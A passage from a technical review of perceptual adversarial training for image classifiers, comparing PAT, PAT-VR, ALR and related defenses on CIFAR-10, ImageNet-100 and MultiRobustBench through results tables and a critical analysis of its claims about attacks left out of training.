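Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the same kind of relaxation at a single layer. They see a possible advantage in feature changes that match no image, because these may represent failures that the developers' own attacks would miss. To keep the search away from irrelevant features, they clip each altered activation to the range found in the current batch of unaltered images.

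They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for one epoch, attacking either the pixels or the last features before the network averages them over the image, and tested it on 18 held-out attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' collection. Across the attack bounds they tried, feature attacks produced all of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than pixel attacks did. Fine-tuning on pixel attacks made most models less robust to the held-out attacks.

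This method doesn't use human judgments of similarity. Casper and colleagues limit the feature change with either a plain norm or one that adjusts for how much each activation usually varies, and they found no clear difference between the two. Some of the generalization credited to perceptual distances may therefore come just from attacking features. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study didn't include PAT and its network contained implanted trojans (hidden triggers that force a wrong label), which the researchers were also trying to remove.

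### Variation regularization

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, keep PAT's attack on the image and change what the network learns from it. Besides the allowed image with the highest loss, they look for the two allowed images that the network treats most differently. If N(x) is the set of allowed images and h(x) is the network's features, the *variation* is

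$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

In the main experiments, h is the whole network and its "features" are the raw class scores. PAT-VR, the combination with PAT, minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in N(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

The second term doesn't use the label, so it can be large even when the network classifies every allowed image correctly. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the scores range from (6, 0) for one allowed image to (2, 0) for another. The worst cross-entropy loss is only 0.13. The variation is 4, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.4, about three times the loss. A network whose scores change this much within the bound may well misclassify images just outside it.

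The researchers adapt Fast-LPA to find the two images. They start from two noisy copies of the original and adjust both at once to increase the difference between their scores, while penalizing each copy for any LPIPS distance beyond the bound. As in PAT, they don't project the final images.

### The bound and its condition

Variation comes from a theorem about training on one set of changes, S, and facing a larger set, T, that contains it. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation over T. The gap in loss is then at most that variation times the fastest rate at which the loss can respond to the features:

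$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

Here σ limits how fast the class scores change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores.

A defender who doesn't know T can't compute or reduce 𝒱(h, T). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume an *expansion function*, which bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. The bound must hold for every network under consideration and fall to zero as the variation over S does. If such a function exists, reducing a network's variation over the training set also limits how much worse it can do on the larger one.

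The rule doesn't always exist. For example, if S contains only the original image, every network has zero variation on S, regardless of how much it varies on other images. The researchers prove that the rule exists for linear features and Lp sets, as long as the features aren't vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others.

For deep networks they have only measurements. They computed both variations for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 classifiers trained on Lp attacks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. The measurements covered Lp and StAdv changes but not sets defined by LPIPS, so the case for PAT-VR rests mainly on its test results.

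Even where they measured the line, its predictions are poor. For a classifier trained at an L∞ bound of 8/255, the line predicts a loss of 12.85 at 16/255, and the actual loss is 2.44. With the penalty, the prediction falls to 3.64 and the actual loss to 1.76. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so neither prediction rules out complete failure. In two of the 12 published comparisons, the actual loss is higher than the prediction, which could not happen if the line were a valid upper bound. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and that they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks.

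### Results on CIFAR-10

They trained ResNet-50 classifiers with AlexNet-bounded PAT and different penalty strengths. The PPGD and LPA tests used an AlexNet bound of 0.5 for every model.

| Training ε | λ | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 3.7% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 21.9% | 2.2% |
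| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 48.7% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 72.1% | 28.2% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 56.7% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 56.9% | 30.8% |

At ε = 0.5, the penalty raises union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%. Nearly all of this gain comes from higher accuracy against StAdv, while accuracy against the two pixel attacks falls by about 7 points. Raising the training bound from ε = 0.5 to ε = 1 without the penalty has the same effect, but it lowers clean accuracy by 15 points, compared with only 1.5 points for adding the penalty at ε = 0.5. The penalized model also beats Laidlaw and colleagues' self-bounded PAT by 3 points in union accuracy and almost 3 points in clean accuracy.

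At ε = 1, union accuracy rises only from 27.8% to 28.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Each row is one trained model, and the λ = 0 figures at this bound come from Laidlaw and colleagues' paper.

The gains against LPA are much larger, from 2.2% to 29.7% at ε = 0.5 and from 9.8% to 30.8% at ε = 1. The first comparison is more reliable because the same team trained and tested both models. Differences in attack settings may account for part of the second gain. They could also explain why accuracy against PPGD jumps by 30 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.05 and then hardly changes, given how sensitive PPGD is to its settings.

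The LPA result seems to need both the perceptual attack and the penalty. A ResNet-18 trained on L2 attacks with a strong variation penalty classified only 4.1% of images correctly under both LPA and its training attack. PAT alone at ε = 0.5 had 2.2% accuracy under LPA. The combination reached 29.7%, far above either figure, though the networks differ.

The penalty requires a second search, which moves two images instead of one. The researchers say this can triple the computation needed for training with Lp attacks, and PAT-VR probably has a similar overhead. For L2 training, they found a version that needs less computation, using one attack step instead of ten for both terms. It reached a union accuracy of 10.1%, compared with 11.8% for the full version and 0.3% for ten-step training without the penalty. One step did not work well for L∞ training, and they report no one-step version of PAT-VR.

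They also list lower clean accuracy as a limitation. This applies mostly to Lp training, where one L∞-trained ResNet-18 fell from 82.8% to 72.9% clean accuracy. With PAT-VR, clean accuracy drops by at most 1.5 points, possibly because the penalty is weaker. The λ for PAT-VR never exceeds 0.1, compared with 0.5 for that L∞ model.

### Simpler penalties

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, replace the pair of images with a single one. Their *adversarial ℓ2 regularization* (ALR) penalizes the largest distance between the class scores of the original and those of any allowed image:

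$$\max_{x'\in N(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert_2 .$$

ALR can't exceed the variation because the original is an allowed image, and the variation can't exceed twice ALR because of the triangle inequality. Lowering one therefore limits the other, and ALR requires optimizing only one image.

They also prove a bound on the gap in loss between two attacks that doesn't require one attack's set of changes to contain the other's. The bound depends on the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, plus a term for the error in estimating this from a finite sample. Training reduces only the known attack's part of the sum, so the defender still has to hope that the unknown attack's part falls too.

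Their main aim is to update classifiers as new attacks appear, but they also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on a single attack and tested them on 12, including JPEG, elastic, snow and wood-grain changes and the usual four. They compared the two penalties with an even simpler one that uses random pixel noise and needs no search.

| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
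|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| L2 | Variation | 90.0% | 70.4% | 13.4% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| L2 | ALR | 89.6% | 70.3% | 17.4% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| L2 | Uniform noise | 88.3% | 66.7% | 26.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| L∞ | None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| L∞ | Variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| L∞ | ALR | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
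| L∞ | Uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

ALR does about as well as variation. Noise gives the highest union accuracy for both training attacks, but it lowers accuracy against the attack used in training, by 10 points when that attack is L∞. Union accuracy is below 10% in every row, so most images remain vulnerable to at least one attack under all three penalties.

Results with a stronger ALR penalty cast doubt on the need for a learned distance. With λ = 1, a classifier trained only on L2 attacks reached 89.4% clean accuracy and 31.3% union accuracy over L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv, both higher than any PAT-VR model. The test was easier in some ways than Laidlaw and colleagues' test, since the L2 bound was 0.5 instead of 1 and the StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks ran for 20 steps instead of 200. The classifier also used a different network, a WideResNet-28-10. Still, the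 same kind of network had a union accuracy of only 1.2% without the penalty, so the penalty clearly accounts for most of the gain. A fair comparison would train PAT and L2 models with the same network and penalty and test both on the same attacks, including LPA. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report no tests against LPIPS attacks.

### Newer distances

PAT could also use a different distance, such as DreamSim, which fine-tunes large pretrained image models on human similarity judgments and predicts those judgments better than LPIPS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies adversarial training to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and obtains distances that are accurate and more robust to adversarial attacks. That training makes the metric robust, not a classifier, but PAT could then use the metric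 to bound the perturbations it trains a classifier on.

Fast-LPA would need little more than a new bound to use CLIP's features, but every attack step would run through an encoder much larger than AlexNet. RLAT is less flexible because its derivation treats the classifier as a head on the same features that define the distance. With CLIP, the classifier would therefore have to be built on CLIP's encoder.

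*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces human similarity with a threat model called "projected displacement". This model uses the training data to estimate the boundaries between classes, and rates a change as more dangerous if it moves the image toward a different class. The set of allowed changes therefore depends on the classification task. The paper leaves designing a training method for this threat model to others.

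## Accuracy against attacks left out of training

The main test of PAT is its accuracy against attacks not used in training. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 32.5% for self-bounded PAT and 25.5% for AlexNet-bounded PAT, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

Laidlaw and colleagues say in their abstract that PAT more than doubles the accuracy of the next best model. That is true on ImageNet-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where the two PAT models reached 21.9% and 27.8%. A model trained on all four test attacks, using whichever had the highest loss, reached 21.4%. Another, trained with manifold regularization, a penalty from Jin and Rinard that also aims at unseen attacks, reached 21.2%. The ImageNet-100 results include neither of these methods, so PAT's larger lead there comes partly from weaker competition. Still, without training on any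 of the test attacks, PAT matched the model trained on all four.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for PAT and for training on a single kind of attack:

| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | about 87% | below 5% | 49.0% | 19% | 4.8% | 55% |
| StAdv attacks | 86.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| ReColorAdv attacks | 93.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
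| PAT, self-bounded, ε = 0.5 | 82.4% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded, ε = 1 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |

Training on warps or color changes gives almost no protection against other attacks. The L2-trained model does better, averaging 33.6% accuracy against L∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv, none of which were used in its training. The PAT models average 49.2% and 53.6% against the same three attacks.

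PAT's broader robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images and against pixel attacks. The AlexNet-bounded model misclassifies 28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about twice as many as the L∞-trained model. Its accuracy against L∞ attacks is 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for L∞ training. L∞ training is therefore the better choice for a defender who expects only L∞ attacks. But when Laidlaw and colleagues plot clean accuracy against union accuracy, at least one PAT model on each dataset improves on the best trade-offs from ordinary adversarial training.

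### Where the gains come from

Union accuracy depends heavily on the attack a model handles worst, so two models can differ more in union accuracy than they do on most attacks. A wider ImageNet-100 test in the paper's first draft shows this. It uses ten attacks other than PPGD and LPA: L∞, L2, L1, three JPEG variants, snow, elastic, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The attacks use the large bounds, but each has to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class. The last column below averages the results for all ten attacks, and the last row gives each attack's result against a model trained on that attack.

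| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG (L∞) | Elastic | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 78.5% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 5.2% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| L2 attacks | 75.0% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 68.2% | 42.4% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.8% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 63.6% | 50.5% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 56.2% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 78.1% | 63.1% | 51.8% | 68.6% | 47.1% | 23.9% | 47.7% | 55.6% |
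| The attack being tested | varies | 63.9% | 54.4% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 72.9% |

On average, self-bounded PAT is only 3.5 points more accurate than L2 training. It is slightly worse on the L∞, L2, L1 and snow attacks and on two of the JPEG variants. Its lead comes mostly from gains of 8 to 27 points on the two warping attacks and ReColorAdv. Fixing these weaknesses of L2 training is valuable because an attacker will look for them, but PAT's average lead would be much smaller on a set of attacks with fewer warps and color changes.

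PAT comes close to attack-specific training against L∞ and L2 attacks, but against StAdv the better PAT model is 30 points less accurate than the model trained on that attack. The claim in the draft's abstract that PAT comes close on every attack is therefore too strong.

### Similar distances and shared victims

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the generalization to the fact that equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances, so one bound can cover noise, warps and color shifts. This is a sound reason to expect some transfer, but it describes averages. On CIFAR-10, the average test attack lies beyond the training bounds of both PAT models, so many of the test images were outside the range PAT was supposed to cover.

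Laidlaw and colleagues also compare which ImageNet-100 images each attack succeeds on. They report that LPA fooled the classifier on about 72% of test images. Roughly a quarter of the images were vulnerable to LPA alone, and only 0.5% were vulnerable to L2 or StAdv but not to LPA. About 99% of the images vulnerable to L2 or StAdv were therefore also vulnerable to LPA. They take this as validation that the NPTM encompasses the other two threat models.

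The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because LPA succeeded on nearly every image it could. In the first draft's ImageNet-100 table, the adversarially trained and PAT models that resist several kinds of attack classify between 73% and 79% of unaltered images correctly. If the classifier in this comparison was similar, LPA fooled it on between 92% and 99% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Any attack that successful would fool the classifier on most of the same images as L2 and StAdv, even if it made completely different changes.

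StAdv and LPA can also fool the classifier on the same photograph with different changes. StAdv's warped image could be far outside the LPIPS bound, while LPA finds some other change within it. Measuring the LPIPS distance of each StAdv image would show directly which ones are outside the bound, and on CIFAR-10 the average distances suggest that many of them are.

### The size of the bound

PAT's results on CIFAR-10 change drastically with the training bound. The three models below are all AlexNet-bounded. Dai and colleagues trained the ε = 0.5 model as a baseline for their variation penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained the other two. LPA uses an AlexNet bound of 0.5 in every row.

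| Training ε | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 16.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 33.2% | 71.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% |

Doubling the bound from 0.5 to 1 makes the model 13 times as accurate on the union of attacks, so the claim that "PAT resists unseen attacks" is incomplete unless it states the bound.

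The table also suggests a limit to how much a larger bound can raise union accuracy. At ε = 0.5, StAdv limits union accuracy. At ε = 1, union accuracy is 27.8%, less than a percentage point below accuracy against L∞, so almost every image the model classifies correctly under the L∞ attack is also classified correctly under the other three. Accuracy against L∞ falls as the bound grows, and if that trend continued beyond ε = 1, union accuracy would have to fall too.

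Choosing the right ε without seeing the test attacks is harder. Laidlaw and colleagues' human judgments aren't enough to determine it, because they cover only ImageNet-100 and show no sharp threshold. A defender could also use accuracy under LPA, which requires no list of held-out attacks. In this table, accuracy under LPA is highest at ε = 1, which also gives the best union accuracy. But it would not work as well for comparing versions of PAT. The self-bounded model has 2.1% accuracy under LPA, about the same as the AlexNet-bounded model at ε = 0.5, but its union accuracy is ten times as high.

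### Beating the specialists

In two of the CIFAR-10 results, PAT is more accurate against an attack than a model trained specifically on that attack. AlexNet-bounded PAT gets 64.5% against StAdv, while the model trained on StAdv gets 53.9%. Self-bounded PAT gets 71.0% against ReColorAdv, while the model trained on ReColorAdv gets 65.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues found this surprising and conjectured that training on a wider range of changes makes PAT's robustness generalize better to new images. They tested this by retraining the attack-specific models with double the bound.

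| Training | Clean | Union | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| StAdv, double bound | 83.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 76.1% | 13.9% |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| ReColorAdv, double bound | 92.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 81.2% |

With the larger bound, both specialists beat PAT by about 10 points or more and lose only one or two points of clean accuracy. PAT's apparent advantage over specialist training therefore resulted from how strong the training attacks were.

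The first draft did not have this surprising result. Its StAdv-trained model has the same clean, StAdv and ReColorAdv accuracy as the double-bound model above, and its ReColorAdv-trained model matches the other double-bound model on the same three measures. The draft evidently compared PAT with the stronger specialists, which outperformed it.

The control is also the best evidence that a large bound alone does not explain PAT's accuracy. Doubling the range of warps raised accuracy against warps by 22 points but barely changed accuracy against pixel attacks. Union accuracy stayed at or near zero for both specialist models. Training on larger changes helps against the same kind of attack, but protection against several kinds requires training on more varied changes. There is no matching control for L∞ and L2 training, which already transfer better than StAdv, and a larger L2 bound might close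 part of the gap to PAT.

### Are the held-out attacks really unforeseen?

Dai and colleagues object that "unforeseen" is the wrong word for these tests. They note that the LPIPS attack is the strongest one tested and that its set of allowed images contains a large portion of the other attacks' sets, so a model trained on the LPIPS set has, in a sense, already been trained on much of the others.

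Their definition makes the point precise. Let S(x) be the changes to image x that the defender trains on and T(x) the changes the attacker can make. If T(x) lies inside S(x), the attacker is *foreseen*. If T(x) contains S(x) and more besides, the attacker is *unforeseen*. The foreseen case is easy because the worst image in a set can't be worse than the worst image in a larger set around it:

$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

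A model with a low worst-case loss on S necessarily has a low one on T, without generalizing to a new kind of attack.

PAT is meant to cover attacks without naming them. In their conference slides, Laidlaw and colleagues give as their key idea that most existing kinds of attack are subsets of the set of all imperceptible changes. An engineer can harden a model against the LPIPS set without anticipating StAdv. If StAdv falls inside that set, the method has worked as intended.

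The reply successfully defends the method's usefulness, but the objection is right about the limits of the experiments, since success against attacks inside the set used in training is little evidence of success against attacks outside it. The CIFAR-10 tests don't fit neatly into either of Dai and colleagues' categories, because the test attacks overlap with that set and also extend beyond it.

Even without a perceptual metric, a model can resist an attack left out of training if the attacks used in training cover the changes it makes. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes a method that trains only on L∞ and L1 attacks, where L1 limits the sum of all pixel changes. The resulting models resist L2 attacks about as well as L2-trained models do. Geometry explains this for a linear classifier, because robustness to both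 L∞ and L1 attacks implies robustness to every mixture of their allowed changes, and those mixtures include all L2 changes up to a certain size.

The same paper gives PAT an outside test on L1, which Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results leave out. It compares the released PAT model with two Lp-trained models of the same architecture, before and after three epochs of fine-tuning on L∞ and L1:

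| Original training | Clean | L∞ | L2, ε = 0.5 | L1, ε = 12 | Union of the three | Union after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 88.7% | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| L2 | 91.5% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 27.0% | 23.0% | 41.7% |
| PAT | 82.6% | 31.1% | 62.4% | 33.6% | 27.7% | 42.3% |

Before fine-tuning, PAT has the highest union accuracy, which confirms that its robustness transfers to another attack. But it leads L2 training by less than 5 points, and its clean accuracy is 9 points lower. Fine-tuning then raises all three models above 41% and removes PAT's lead. When the defender knows which attacks to expect, training on them for a few epochs helps much more than starting from PAT.

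### Changes further from the training set

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their models on images altered without an adversary, using standard collections with 15 random corruptions such as noise, blur, bad weather and digital artifacts. The score measures how much each corruption raises a model's error relative to the rise for AlexNet, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the self-bounded and AlexNet-bounded PAT models scored 0.50 and 0.49, L2 training 0.54 and L∞ training 0.57. On ImageNet-100, the PAT models scored 0.37 and 0.39, L2 training 0.41 and L∞ training 0.42. L2 training did better on CIFAR-10 noise, as expected of a model trained on pixel noise.

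The advantage is consistent but small, and the measure favors PAT. It subtracts a model's error on unaltered images, so it does not penalize a model for being inaccurate on those images. The AlexNet-bounded model has the best score on CIFAR-10 but the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in the comparison.

PAT fares worse on large, smooth changes chosen by an adversary. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined changes in hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. Each change has a single setting, such as the angle of rotation, which the attack adjusts by gradient steps to raise the loss. The attack applies the changes one after another, either in random order or in an order that it also optimizes. Their own defense trains on such combinations. These are their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50 models:

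| Training | Five changes, random order | Five changes, optimized order | The same plus L∞, optimized order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 31.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 28.9% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 23.4% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| These combinations | 69.9% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Both PAT models do worse than the L∞-trained model, and their lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap. With the optimized order, the L∞ model correctly classifies 24% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 21% for the self-bounded PAT model and 17% for the AlexNet-bounded one. A model with no adversarial training does much better than all three until the L∞ attack is added.

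People can easily notice a strong change of hue or a rotation, so many of these images probably fall outside the perceptual threat model that PAT is designed to resist. But the result shows that the ReColorAdv score does not establish general robustness to color changes. A model trained with PAT can resist limited color shifts and still be unusually sensitive to larger ones.

### What accuracy under LPA rules out

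Another problem with using the containment argument to explain PAT's success is that the models are not robust on the large set. Under LPA, the self-bounded model keeps 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, and the AlexNet-bounded model keeps 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

The clearest case is the CIFAR-10 model trained with AlexNet distances at ε = 1. LPA with AlexNet distances at 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. Every image within 0.5 is also within 1, so the model's accuracy over the full set of changes allowed in training can't be higher than 9.8%. If all four test attacks stayed inside that set, containment would guarantee only that union accuracy is at least as high as accuracy over the set. The measured union accuracy is 27.8%, so at least 18 points must come from something else. Many of the attacked test images are outside the set, so even the first 9.8 points aren't guaranteed.

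The 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 needs more careful interpretation because that model trained with its own distances, while the attack used AlexNet's. When LPA is bounded at 0.25 by the model's own distance, the model keeps at least 39.6% accuracy. A stronger attack might lower this, but current evidence suggests the model is moderately robust on roughly the set it trained on. If the held-out attacks stayed within that set, that could explain the union accuracy of 32.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how many ImageNet-100 attacks did, and on CIFAR-10 the average attack was well outside the set bounded by the model's own distance.

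The AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 model falls between these cases. Its accuracy under LPA is 23.5% at a bound of 0.25 and 1.6% at 0.5, and its union accuracy over the five held-out attacks is 25.5%. If its training bound was 0.25, as in the released commands, containment could explain most of the union accuracy, provided again that the test attacks stay within that distance of the originals.

### Possible explanations

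A model can be vulnerable somewhere in a large set of changes and still withstand most narrow attacks. LPA can make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance small, so it needs only one weakness anywhere in that set. StAdv is limited to smooth warps, and ReColorAdv to uniform color changes. PAT may remove many weaknesses but not all of them, so that LPA still finds one for nearly every image while the narrower attacks often fail. This explanation fits the low LPA figures and the higher union figures, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to run LPA many times from different starting points and count how often it succeeds on PAT models and on L2-trained ones.

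Another possibility is that PAT makes the network's features more stable in general. Dai and colleagues' penalty on feature movement improves PAT, but at ε = 1 it raises accuracy under LPA by 21 points and union accuracy by only one. The L∞ attack limits union accuracy at that bound, and the penalty barely changes accuracy against it. Evidently, weak robustness on the LPIPS set is not now the main limit on accuracy against the held-out attacks.

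The size of the perturbations used in training clearly matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models trained against one kind of attack with a doubled bound still have no defense against other kinds.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own explanation, that LPIPS matches human sight, would predict that a better match gives better robustness. The first draft contains a result that points the other way. One CIFAR-10 model used distances from an ordinary ResNet-50, and another used distances from a ResNet-50 hardened against L2 attacks. In the draft's perceptual study, which used ImageNet-100 images, hardening a ResNet-50 against L2 made its distances agree less with human judgments. Yet PAT with the hardened network was much more robust:

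| Network that sets the bound | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 38.4% | 43.9% | 7.7% | 62.7% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 hardened against L2 | 75.8% | 52.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% | 73.2% | 8.7% |

The second model matches the draft's L∞-trained model on L∞ attacks (52.0% vs. 52.4%). These scores come from ordinary PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower them. The 13-point drop in clean accuracy suggests that the hardened network allowed larger changes at its bound. That could explain the higher accuracy against StAdv, but probably not the gains of about 14 points against both L∞ and L2, since a larger AlexNet bound lowered accuracy against those attacks. The choice of network therefore seems to matter for reasons other than its agreement with people. Isolating those reasons would require training PAT with several networks at bounds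 that give the same clean accuracy.

Finally, some of the gain may come from the choice of training settings, which Laidlaw and colleagues judged by accuracy on these same attacks. Tests on attacks not used to develop PAT can show how much of the advantage remains, and a later benchmark of 180 attacks includes many of them.

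## Broader benchmarks and later defenses

*MultiRobustBench* scores 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests included five of these types (L∞, L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv and LPIPS attacks) but left out L1 attacks, elastic warps and two kinds of JPEG attack. None of the 16 classifiers was trained on all nine types.

The PAT model in the benchmark is the AlexNet-bounded one trained at ε = 1. Of the benchmark's 180 attacks, 20 are LPIPS attacks, the type PAT was trained on, with bounds of up to 0.5, half the training bound. The benchmark also includes PAT-VR, which members of the same team had developed.

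### The competitiveness ratio

An accuracy of 8% is a poor result against a weak attack but may be a good one against an attack that no known model resists. *MultiRobustBench* therefore compares each model with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack in question. If acc(h, P) is model h's accuracy under attack P, and acc\*(P) is the average accuracy of three such specialists, the *competitiveness ratio* has two versions:

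$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)} .$$

Suppose there are only two attacks, and the specialists reach 80% accuracy against the first and 50% against the second. A model with 60% and 5% accuracy scores 75 (60/80) and 10 (5/50), so its average score is 42.5 and its worst-case score is 10. The specialists are small networks, so a larger model can score above 100 on some attacks.

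The strongest attacks in the benchmark go well beyond the usual bounds. The L∞ attacks, for example, reach 0.1, about three times the common 8/255. With changes of that size, Sharif and colleagues could alter CIFAR-10 images so that people labeled only 36% correctly. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy partly corrects for this, since specialists are also less accurate on such images. Even so, a low worst-case score may come from an attack that people would notice.

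### PAT's place on the leaderboards

These are the top three models by each score:

| Ranking | Training | Network | Clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with MNG, extra data | WideResNet-28-10 | 88.9% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | L2 attacks, a million synthetic images | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.8% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with MNG | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 63.54 |
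| Worst case, 1st | PAT-VR | ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 3.30 |
| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularization | ResNet-18 | 72.1% | 2.47 |

The Meta Noise Generator (MNG) method trains a classifier on one randomly chosen Lp attack per image. It also penalizes the classifier for giving different predictions on the original image, the attacked copy and a noisy copy. A second network learns to produce the noise.

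The top three models in the worst-case ranking place fourth to sixth in the average ranking, with PAT sixth. Training on pixel attacks alone can therefore do better than PAT on average over a broad set of attacks, with much higher clean accuracy. However, the comparison is confounded because the top models in the average ranking all use a different network from PAT, and two of them had more training data.

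PAT ranks second in the worst case, but its accuracy there is below chance. A specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so PAT's ratio of 3.04 means that some attack reduces its accuracy to 3.04% or less, while random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score at least 10 and lead the ranking, if the rules didn't exclude models without useful gradients. The gap between PAT-VR and PAT is also tiny, at most about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy if the same attack is the worst for both.

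The choice of attacks may help the LPIPS-trained models here. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, LPA at a bound of 0.5 cut the accuracy of L∞-trained and L2-trained CIFAR-10 models to between 0% and 0.3%. Including LPIPS attacks is reasonable, but they alone could put Lp-trained models near the bottom of a worst-case ranking.

*MultiRobustBench* also measures how abruptly a model's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. For each attack the model trained on, it finds other attacks on which the specialists' error is within three percentage points, then divides the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in the specialists' error. The largest result is the model's *stability constant*, and lower is better. PAT's constant is 5,823 and PAT-VR's is 4,947, while the L2-trained models' constants range from 458 to 1,110.

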